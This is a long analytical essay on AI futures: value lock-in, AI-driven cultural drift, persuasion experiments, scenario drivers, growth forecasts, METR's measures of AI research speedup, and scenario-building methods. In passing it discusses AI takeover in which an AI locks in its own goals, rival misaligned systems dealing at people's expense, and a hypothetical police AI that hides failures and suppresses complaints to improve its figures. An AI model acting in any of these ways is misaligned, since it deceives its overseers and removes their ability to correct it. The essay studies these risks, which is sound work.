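A government or an AI that could block the Earth's sunlight would leave a gap for people only if it cared about them. Nobody who has held power has yet made their values permanent, but some scenarios suggest that advanced AI would let somebody do so. The danger in other scenarios is that values keep changing, machines increasingly determine which ideas spread, and culture gradually stops serving people.

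### How values change now

Arguments sometimes change people's values, though it is unclear how often. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill considers reason, reflection and empathy the most important ways to improve moral views. The economist Robin Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that expert deliberation probably hasn't been a large force so far. AI could give everyone a patient partner to argue with. It could also give each group its own persuasive tools, and Clarke and Whittlestone worry that society would then split into communities that hardly talk to each other.

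Much of culture spreads by imitation, as people pick up beliefs and habits from their parents, their friends and what they read or watch. As AI systems write more of that material and recommend more of the rest, people will increasingly imitate patterns that come from a few models.

Values also change because people die. The physicist Max Planck thought that science usually advances when a younger generation replaces an older one, and MacAskill suspects that moral progress may work similarly. Much longer lives would weaken this process, as would the ability to choose the values of the next generation, whether AI systems or children.

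Finally, groups compete, and Clarke and Whittlestone think this competition has shaped history more than any deliberate attempt to put values into practice. The rulers of Tokugawa Japan largely eliminated firearms and preserved a social order dominated by samurai for over 200 years. After 1853, the threat of Western colonisation forced the country to take up guns again, along with Western customs that its elite had opposed. AI could end such competition by giving one power an overwhelming lead, or make it faster and less dependent on people.

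### How AI could make values permanent

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the case for permanence in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They define lock-in as an event before which the long-run outcome for some feature of the world is notably uncertain, and after which far fewer outcomes have a serious chance. The feature may still change. For example, a society could lock in values that include rules for their own revision.

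MacAskill summarises their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose that one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It could:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it, for example by making all police and military robots obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building disloyal ones.
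3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack or accident destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check whether newer systems, which change as they learn, still have the same goals.

Human institutions cannot question their founders after they die. American judges, for example, have to infer what the framers of the Constitution meant. MacAskill compares the original AGI to the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, whom a court could summon and ask. Two rival countries could make a treaty permanent in the same way, provided each could inspect the goals of the other's armed AI systems. Such inspection would require a much better understanding of neural networks than anyone has today.

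The AGI would have to deal with everything that has brought down earlier regimes. The table lists the main threats, how AI could remove them and what would have to be true for that to work.

| Threat to a regime | How AI could remove it | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders die, and their successors want something else | Leaders live much longer or run as digital copies, or an AI with fixed goals replaces them | Goals that stay the same while the system keeps learning |
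| Citizens, soldiers or police rebel | Machines do the policing, and designers create new beings who like the regime | Reliable alignment and control over who builds armed systems |
| Rivals conquer or outcompete it | One power dominates, or defending territory becomes much easier than attacking it | A decisive lead, or technology that permanently favours defenders |
| Inventions, disasters or mistakes upset it | AI forecasts and manages most shocks, and eventually little remains to invent | Technology close to its limits |

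MacAskill thinks the citizens of a permanent dictatorship would probably be content, because the regime could design them that way. It would then have little need to spy on them. Values could also become fixed without a dictator. If well-meaning parents could choose their children's moral beliefs, they might pass on the errors of their time. Adults might also alter themselves. A believer could make their faith immune to evidence, and social pressure might push people to make their disgust at an unpopular opinion permanent.

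Some rulers would certainly want to make their values permanent. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

A ruler could stay in power indefinitely without planning that far ahead. A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such periods, each twice as long as the last, would span 10,230 years, but the process works only if each period is safer than the one before. If every period carried a 10% risk of collapse, the government would have about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. If the risk started at 10% and halved with each period, it would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

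Lock-in need not be bad for the people who live under it. MacAskill points out that the American constitution has preserved some liberal values for about 250 years, and that AI-enforced institutions could preserve them for much longer. He expects what happens this century to determine about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgement and depends on AGI arriving in time.

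### Would the values really stay fixed?

Hanson objects that living forever doesn't keep anyone's values stable. Companies, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it stops working properly if nobody maintains it. He also doubts that an AGI would store its values in a separate part that stays the same while the rest of the system learns. He thinks one power could plausibly take over the world only if a single AI improved itself so fast that nobody could keep up, and he is sceptical of that scenario.

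Software seems a better comparison than companies and nations, since their members come and go and they have no exact copy of their founders to consult. An AGI trained in 2040 may have no concept for a question that first comes up in 2400. If it learns the concept, its goals may shift. If it doesn't, it can't tell whether a newer system is answering the question loyally. The original AGI would also have to check successors far more capable than itself, the same problem people face in overseeing AI.

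To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need to keep its annual risk of collapse to about 1 in 1.4 million. Nobody has built an institution nearly that stable, and nobody could test one in advance. Lasting a few centuries would require far less stability, and that would still be long enough to matter to the people living under a bad regime.

### Culture that no longer needs people

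In their chapter on culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. Some, such as recipes and currency, help the people who adopt them, while others spread like parasites by exploiting psychological weaknesses. But all of them have needed human hosts, which has limited the harm they could do. A culture that badly damaged its own community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others.

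AI could remove this limit by taking over people's part in the process. It already produces songs, stories and essays cheaply and tailors them to individuals. It could later choose, summarise and interpret most of what people see, and AI systems could exchange a growing share of culture among themselves. Cultural variants that AI can easily interpret and pass on would then have an advantage, whether or not they benefited people.

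The clearest early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Unrelated models from other companies could then produce the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could test new ways of capturing attention much faster than people learn to resist them. They note that societies took decades to develop "cultural antibodies" against spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction. The speed would be dangerous even if every system were trying to produce things that people like.

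People would have good reasons to go along with this. AI companions can offer patience and affection that many people struggle to get from others. Once enough social life runs through AI, avoiding it could be as impractical as going to court without a lawyer.

In a mild outcome, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but which have little influence on the states around them. In a severe outcome, an ideology that is terrible for people could keep spreading because AI systems sustain it, and people might become a resource in cultural battles they can hardly follow.

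Institutions can go wrong in a similar way. Clarke and Whittlestone imagine police forces that rely on AI trained to reduce reported crime. At first, reported crime falls and policing seems to improve, so governments train fewer human officers. Later, the systems learn to lower the figure by hiding failures and suppressing complaints as well. By then, people depend on a police force that puts good statistics ahead of safety, although nobody chose this.

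Sydney is fairly weak evidence for the larger claim. People spread it because they found it fascinating. It did little harm, and companies now usually modify their models to prevent anything similar. Human attention and money still determine most of what succeeds. Jedlička also argues that, in gradual scenarios generally, societies may push back. The concern about speed seems better supported because it doesn't require AI systems to become an audience with its own tastes.

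Hanson also thinks about culture in evolutionary terms, but he fears limits on competition more than competition itself. He guesses that competition may eventually make values more alike, and would do so much faster if central organisations or global mobs regulated that competition. He suspects that many people support such regulation because they think they know the best values and fear that those values would lose. In his later writing on cultural drift, he describes a related danger, that cultures facing too little competition change in harmful ways and nothing corrects them.

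Kulveit and colleagues agree with Hanson that competition between communities has protected people in the past, but not that it would continue to do so. Competition eliminates cultures that ruin their members, but only while cultures need members to succeed. If machines could keep a society rich and powerful without relying on its people, more competition would not help them. Hanson's warning about regulators has more force as long as societies need people.

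### What experiments show about AI's influence

Researchers have tested AI persuasion more thoroughly than most of these mechanisms. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts chose their own issues, did research, practised live for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

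AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, coached experts could match it. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

These results count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case for AI as a normal technology. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interests, so the results don't contradict the prediction as worded, but they do show a large gap in general persuasive skill. The results are also limited to text, so they don't show how AI compares with a canvasser who can make eye contact at the door or a friend who has built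 up trust over years.

The evidence on whether AI makes people's writing more alike is more mixed. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) summarises two earlier controlled experiments. In one, Doshi and Hauser found that writers who received ideas from AI produced stories that readers judged individually more creative but that resembled each other more. In the other, Padmakumar and He found that writing with a model trained on human feedback made different authors' texts less diverse. The randomised trials in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) also found that AI can influence the views and judgements people express.

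Similar wording doesn't necessarily mean similar ideas, however. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science website, from 2019 to mid-2026, measuring its surface wording and its problem-solving strategies separately. The wording became more alike, but the strategies did not. People also increasingly started their random number generators with 42, an old programmers' joke from a Douglas Adams novel. AI seems to have strengthened this existing human convention.

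Some measurements may exaggerate how alike the models are. The "Artificial Hivemind" paper of 2025 asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and found that nearly all the answers fell into two clusters. But metaphors about time would have much in common even if a different person wrote each one. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and 750 answers, and attributed much of the apparent convergence to the shared prompt.

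We can't infer much from these results about values in 2050. A donation or a change in wording is much smaller than a change in what someone thinks is right, and lock-in and drift would both take many rounds of influence. People may also become warier of AI as they get used to it. In politics, opposing sides might have equally persuasive systems, whose effects could cancel out or exhaust voters. The persuasion results do make it important who controls the systems. If AI persuades by supplying more information, whoever chooses that information could influence millions of conversations at once.

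### How fast could people change their minds?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a century of technological progress happening in ten years. If human thinking didn't speed up too, this would be like living from 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If all of history had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

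Kokotajlo expects human thinking to slow social change as well. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he rejects the calculation that AI systems thinking 100 times as fast as people would produce centuries of social progress in a year, because people still have to accept new ideas at their own speed. But they would be talking to a huge population of fast AI advisers, so he thinks the true pace would be "somewhere in between". In Plan A, he expects that pace to be fast enough to destroy and rebuild today's political factions by 2037. Many ideologies would give way to new ones, partly in response to ideas AI had discovered.

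A range of 1 to 100 times the usual pace is very wide. Advisers could help people understand an argument in an afternoon instead of a month. It's harder to see how they could shorten the time it takes to raise a child or learn what living under a new law is like. Opinions might therefore change much faster than institutions. The eleven years from 2026 to 2037 are also too short for much generational replacement, so most people would have to change their own minds, with help from advisers that someone else designed.

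### Whose values win under each regime

Broad human control leaves the most room for values to change, because people can argue, vote and set up rival institutions. But a majority could still use that freedom to entrench its own views in the next generation, or spend so much time with AI companions that culture drifts anyway.

If a few people are in control, their personalities matter a great deal. MacAskill argues that a global dictator is more likely than the average person to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. Moral progress often depends on having to answer critics, and a dictator could avoid hearing any. A dictator might still reflect carefully or give up power, so control by a few makes lock-in more likely but not certain.

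After a deliberate handover, such as the one Plan A describes for around 2040, a lot would depend on what people had told the AI to enforce. An AI that only prevented coups and nuclear war would leave most of culture open to change, while one that enforced a detailed moral code would preserve any mistakes in it. Under gradual disempowerment, the values that spread might be ones no person had chosen.

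In a takeover, the AI's goals prevail, and it could use the methods of lock-in to keep them in place. MacAskill argues that an AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks this would be bad in the long run must believe that its civilisation would be worse than ours and that events this century can have lasting effects on values. It would then be odd to insist that it makes no lasting difference which humans end up in power.

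### Reflection before permanent choices

MacAskill's best-known proposal is a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then debates what a good future would be, perhaps for centuries, before it fixes any values or settles other star systems. Free speech and political experiments would help better ideas emerge. But someone would have to stop impatient groups from acting before the debate was over, so the world would need to make some institutions permanent to keep something worse from becoming permanent. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox.

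Hanson thinks the paradox is more dangerous than MacAskill admits, because a central power strong enough to hold back competition for centuries might well impose its own values. This is a good objection to a world authority with broad powers. It applies less to an arrangement in which several governments each prevent the others from doing anything irreversible, though such an arrangement would be harder to maintain.

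Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests smaller steps that wouldn't need a world authority. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Developers could build communication tools that even an AI-assisted censor would struggle to block. Citizens could have their own superintelligent advisers. Clarke and Whittlestone similarly suggest AI that questions people's moral reasoning, as Socrates might have. They note that faster moral progress might make no lasting difference unless it came before an irreversible decision.

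Major new laws and institutions could also expire unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years so that no generation could bind the next. Forethought suggests a fixed period, such as 20 years, or a limit based on how much computation has taken place. The two limits could be very different. If AI systems think 100 times as fast as people, they do 20 years of thinking in about ten weeks, which would give a parliament little time to hold hearings.

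Expiry dates are better suited to laws on questions that nobody yet understands well, such as what rights AI systems should have, than to basic protections. A ban on slavery, for example, would lapse if a vote to renew it failed. Expiry dates would also do little to constrain a ruler who had designed the voters and could have made them favor renewal.

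## Which assumptions separate one scenario from another?

A ruler could design an electorate only in a future where AI is extremely capable, obeys that ruler and faces no equally strong rival. If any of these assumptions fails, the world of 2050 looks very different. Six assumptions, often called drivers, explain most of the differences between long-run AI scenarios:

- *Capability*: how much human work AI can do, and by when.
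- *Automated AI research*: how much AI speeds up its own development.
- *Alignment*: how hard it is to align very capable systems.
- *Robots and factories*: how soon machines can do physical work and build more machines.
- *Concentration*: how many companies or countries have the best systems.
- *Cooperation*: whether states can agree on limits and check that others keep to them.

Robots are easy to overlook because most measures of AI progress cover office work and software. But if AI did all cognitive work (about 60% of the economy) at almost no cost and people still had to do the rest, output could rise to only about six times its starting level, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two kinds of work. Robots that could do the remaining work would remove this limit.

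### Two sets of drivers

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) scores five futures from 1 to 5 on six drivers. The scores are relative to what seems plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means much better AI than in 2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Displacement | Security | Distribution | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
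| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A high displacement score means AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them. A high distribution score means many companies and countries compete at the frontier.

Similar AI capabilities can have very different effects on jobs. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, most firms use it to produce more, unemployment stays stable and real wages grow as fast as in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and weak consumer demand cancels almost all the growth Britain might have expected. Displacement is partly an outcome, so a displacement score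 of 4 describes the job losses without explaining them. The difference comes more from how fully companies adopt AI, how much they let it do alone, and the dominance of two American developers, which sends profits abroad.

A larger gap in the set is the lack of a scenario in which people still control superhuman AI, the outcome Plan A aims for. Take-Off is the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and it also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. Readers therefore can't tell from the five scenarios which of its problems come from very capable AI and which come from misalignment or the arms race.

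Other gaps matter more by 2050. The highest capability score describes AI that several longer-run scenarios treat as a starting point, so the scale can't distinguish that AI from a superintelligence running a self-replicating industry. Robots are only part of the capability score, even though the Government Office for Science considers large-scale automation of physical work increasingly likely by 2040 in its two most disruptive futures. The security score combines misalignment with misuse, but an AI that faithfully helps a criminal needs a different remedy from one that deceives its developers. The scenarios also leave out any British policy response so that officials can test their own policies against them, an omission that is sensible for 2030 but unrealistic over 25 years.

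*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), starts with fewer drivers. It sorts five scenarios by whether automated AI research quickly produces general-purpose agents or progress levels off, and by whether one dominant actor develops advanced AI or several compete.

Each scenario has two endings, so the answers to these questions don't fully determine the outcome. In Plateau, a fictional company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt at a breakthrough, using five times as much computing power as any public model. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better, investors pull out, and AI ends up as a cheap and useful tool. In the other, the attempt succeeds, and four months later a rival releases a comparable model that anyone can download. By December 2027, outsiders have removed its safeguards, and ransomware attacks overwhelm shops, logistics networks and local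 governments.

CFG's full method considers more than these two factors, but alignment, robots and cooperation are not among its main questions. The answers also become less informative by 2050. A single dominant actor could be an elected government, a company or a dictator, and the difference matters enormously.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose that AGI arrives in 2035, capable robots soon follow, and only alignment and concentration vary.

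| | One project dominates | Many projects compete |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment works | A few people are in control, unless the project answers to the public. Everyone else depends on what they choose to share. | Broad human control is possible, and voters can tax the output. Competition may still push people out of decisions. |
| Alignment fails | One AI system could take over, and no equal could stop it. | Rival systems might expose each other, or make a deal at people's expense. |

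The size of the economy could be similar in all four cases. If it grew by 2% a year until 2035 and then by 18% a year, the rate in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, output in 2050 would be about 15 times the 2025 level. Wages would probably collapse in every case, because machines could do all the work. Alignment and concentration mainly change who makes decisions, who gets the output and whose values last. They also affect who owns anything in space more than whether industry can get there.

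The bottom row depends on what happens after 2035. AGI need only match people's abilities, and people might contain a misaligned system no more capable than themselves. Takeover becomes much easier to imagine if AGI then automates AI research and leads to superintelligence.

Now suppose that alignment works, many projects compete, and only capability varies. The table uses the same growth rates.

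| Capability | Output in 2050 (2025 = 1) | Wages | Pressure on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by 2050 | 1.6 | Rise roughly with output | Employers and states still need people |
| AGI in 2045 | 3.4 | Collapse by about 2045 | Institutions have had five years in which they could manage without workers |
| AGI in 2035 | 15 | Collapse by about 2035 | They have had fifteen years |

Here the economy and the value of work change the most. Human control may also weaken through gradual disempowerment, even though every system does what its owner wants. In the Government Office for Science's Transformation Economy, people are also likely to lose influence as they delegate more decisions, even if the systems remain secure.

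In reality, the drivers change together. Automated AI research leaves less time for alignment, while cooperation can slow capability growth and spread capabilities more widely. A misaligned AI might also reinvest everything, so output in the bottom row of the first table could grow faster than in the top row. Varying one driver at a time is still useful for spotting weak arguments. For example, expecting AGI in 2035 is not by itself a reason to expect either dictatorship or shared abundance.

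### Do growth forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points, though some are for productivity and others for output. Twelve of the 14 are below 3 points. The other two, at 18 and 30 points, come from models in which machines eventually do all or nearly all human tasks.

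Cunningham concluded that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The inputs to the forecasts mostly support this. Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios assume 100%. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the gap between these economists to three questions, the first of which is what work AI can do.

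But some inputs are about both AI and economics. Whether automating a task is profitable depends on how good AI is at it, what the AI costs and what workers earn. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's formula to their own reading of the evidence and got a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times his.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested Cunningham's claim by asking people to forecast the American economy under the same three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as they are. In that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while AI experts expected 5.3%. The economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80%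 of wealth, up from 71%. These are large changes, but the United States has seen similar levels before.

The institute found that disagreement about how likely each scenario was accounted for only 0.3% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1%, and the rest came from the economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely but made much the same economic forecasts, which is also hard to reconcile with Cunningham's view.

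The survey has weaknesses that could hide disagreement about AI. Two respondents who both imagined rapid progress may have pictured very different machines. The analysis capped growth forecasts at 10%, which limits the influence of anyone expecting explosive growth. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled answers towards past values.

The dispute over bottlenecks helps explain why the two findings differ. Korinek and Suh expect 18% growth when machines can do every task, while the surveyed economists expect 3.5% when machines surpass people at most tasks. Any tasks left to people could be bottlenecks, so part of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much AI can do. But the economists also cited slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and political conflict, which could all persist however capable AI became. Cunningham's explanation therefore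 works well for the gap between published models but explains little of the disagreement among people who accept the same description of AI.

### How fast was AI improving in late 2026?

Evidence from 2026 bears mainly on capability and on automated AI research. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The Government Office for Science cites a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase, or a doubling roughly every three months.

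However, equal multiples of task length do not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early rise in time horizons required little improvement in ability, and anyone who extends the trend to tasks lasting months has to assume that the relationship between length and difficulty will hold there too.

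In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update METR published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. They added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but AI remained weaker at judgement than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

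This matters for an intelligence explosion because research requires judgement as well as code. Developers find it much harder to use trial and error to train AI to choose research directions than to write code, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR also studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, with access to unreleased models, internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times the earlier pace on the company's own index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

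Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still used AI mostly as an assistant. Some estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. Even if a researcher writes code 12 times faster, their research may speed up by less because they still have to wait for experiments.

The study has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index measures tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

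Forecasters who expect fast progress read this evidence differently from those who expect slow progress. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend would predict.

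Both could be right, since AI may be improving quickly at checkable tasks while messy work still holds it back. Naam's comparison covers only a few months and includes little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released similar figures. Employees may also hand over harder tasks as the systems improve, which would hide some of the progress. But real work is the better guide to how soon AI could run a research programme, and the fast view depends on the figures for real work starting to catch up with those for checkable tasks.

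The evidence only partly fits CFG's Plateau scenario. AI does do better where a computer can check the answer, as in the scenario, but METR's results contradict its assumption that progress levels off by late 2026.

The rapid scenario for 2030 is close to AGI with capable robots. Between October 2025 and February 2026, economists gave it a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the general public 18.1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These estimates predate METR's study of Anthropic, so the same people might give higher ones now. Higher estimates might hardly change their economic forecasts, though. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s overall, and 3.5% if the rapid scenario happened. Treating these medians as averages, an economist who raised the chance of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50% and changed nothing else would expect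 growth of about 2.9%.

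## How are scenarios built, and how can they be tested?

The 2.9% growth rate in the last example is an average over very different possible worlds, at most one of which will happen. Scenario writers try to describe these worlds one at a time. Their main methods differ in what they start from and what they produce.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two grid | Two drivers, each with two extremes | Four contrasting scenarios |
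| Morphological analysis | Many drivers, each with a list of possible values | The combinations that can coexist, grouped into a few scenarios |
| Expert panel | Specialists' judgements, often over several rounds | Corrections to a draft, or probabilities |
| Tabletop exercise | People who play governments, companies and so on | One sequence of moves and countermoves per game |
| Step-by-step narrative | The present, plus repeated guesses about what happens next | One detailed story, sometimes with branches |
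| Simulation | Equations and a range for each uncertain number | Many runs, which show how often each result occurs |

### From four combinations to 15 million

The earlier table that crossed alignment with concentration is a two-by-two grid. Such grids are easy to reason through, but they cover only two drivers. The number of combinations grows quickly as writers add more. In an example from Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, three arrival dates for AGI and three levels of alignment difficulty give nine scenarios. Hua and Belfield, who studied European competition law, used five drivers with 486 possible combinations, so they mostly examined the drivers one by one.

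That shortcut misses how drivers interact. For example, early AGI looks worse than late AGI if alignment is hard, but might be better if alignment is easy. Kilian and co-authors kept all 15,116,544 combinations that their 14 drivers allow. They surveyed experts about each driver and used a computer to find four scenarios that matched clusters of answers. The scenarios therefore reflect what those experts believed, and predict the future only as well as the experts do.

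### A worked case of morphological analysis

Morphological analysis removes combinations of outcomes that cannot occur together. The Centre for Future Generations, which has published an unusually full account of how it did this, listed 25 drivers and kept nine. It dropped some, such as a public backlash, because they work through other drivers, and others, such as job losses, because they are consequences. It turned each remaining driver into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times as fast.

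Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team looked for inconsistent pairs and triplets of answers. This leaves far fewer sets to read, because each inconsistent pair eliminates a quarter of the 512. Three of the questions are enough to show the procedure.

| Automated AI research? | Escalating US–China race? | Binding treaty? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Keep |
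| No | No | Yes | Keep |
| No | Yes | No | Strike out |
| No | Yes | Yes | Strike out |
| Yes | No | No | Keep |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keep |
| Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Debatable |

The two deletions follow from one of the think tank's rules, which assumes that governments would not make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automated research brings. In the last row, the two governments would have to sign a treaty while still racing each other, which is odd but possible if one of them cheats.

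The rule is open to doubt. Governments might start a race because they expect automated research, just as the United States began building an atomic bomb before anyone knew it would work.

The think tank describes four such rules, which together would reduce the 512 combinations to 210. Its team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories by judging which futures resembled each other, and this shrank the set by a much larger factor than the rules did. The team also removed some futures for reasons other than consistency. It left out those in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse because misuse mattered more to policymakers, although it did not think such futures unlikely. A future's absence from the published set is therefore not evidence against it.

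Definitions can also cause problems. One rule excludes scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is a treaty. The think tank defines a narrow lead as less than a year in its list of drivers, but as at least a year when explaining the rule. The two conditions conflict only under the first definition, and even then both could hold if the front-runner were Chinese.

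Twenty outside experts reviewed the drafts, and industry employees could not take part. The review borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts give their views, see what the others think and then revise their own. The reviewers changed at least one outcome. In the first drafts, an arms race led to acute conflict, but some reviewers expected a long standoff, so the final version includes both endings.

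Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project were among the reviewers of the think tank's scenarios, so agreement between those scenarios and *AI 2027* is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

The think tank considered giving each scenario a probability but decided not to. It derived its figures for computing power from the stories, so the figures aren't evidence for them. The Government Office for Science, which used a similar method, says its five scenarios aren't mutually exclusive and expects the real future to include parts of each. Giving such scenarios probabilities that add up to 100% would make little sense.

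### Panels, games, stories and simulations

Discussion among experts does not always produce agreement. Convergence Analysis notes that superforecasters and AI experts in a 2022 tournament exchanged arguments for months and had a financial incentive to persuade each other, but the two groups' estimates of extinction risk from AI did not converge.

In a tabletop exercise, each player pursues the interests of their assigned role. This helps reveal moves that a single writer would overlook, but the result depends on who plays. For example, an American playing the Chinese government can only act on an American's idea of what that government wants.

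*AI 2027* drew on about 25 of these exercises and on comments from over 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the race version without aiming for any particular ending. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The slowdown ending is therefore weaker evidence about what is likely, because they knew roughly where it had to finish.

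Simulations make the assumptions easier to inspect. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest model has three inputs, given here with Kokotajlo's median estimates:

- AI currently makes programmers 2 times as fast.
- The gain, meaning the speedup minus 1, doubles every 5 months.
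- The milestone arrives when the speedup reaches 20 times.

The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Their full model also includes changes in computing power and feedback from automated research. They run it many times with different inputs, much as Sytsma did with the RAND model of economic growth. The spread of results shows how uncertain the answer is if the equations are right, but not whether the equations leave something out, so all three authors adjust the results by hand.

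### Scenario scrutiny

Most of these methods explore what might happen in the world, but scenario scrutiny starts with a policy. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether any government, company or person has an obvious reason to act differently. If the story works only because somebody ignores their own interests for no reason, the policy has a problem.

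Retraining programmes are a simple example. If AI takes over office work and displaced workers train for manual jobs, the scenario's writer has to say how many such jobs there are and how long automated researchers would take to develop robots that can do them too. Similarly, someone proposing to "beat China" to AGI has to say what the United States would do with a year's lead before China caught up.

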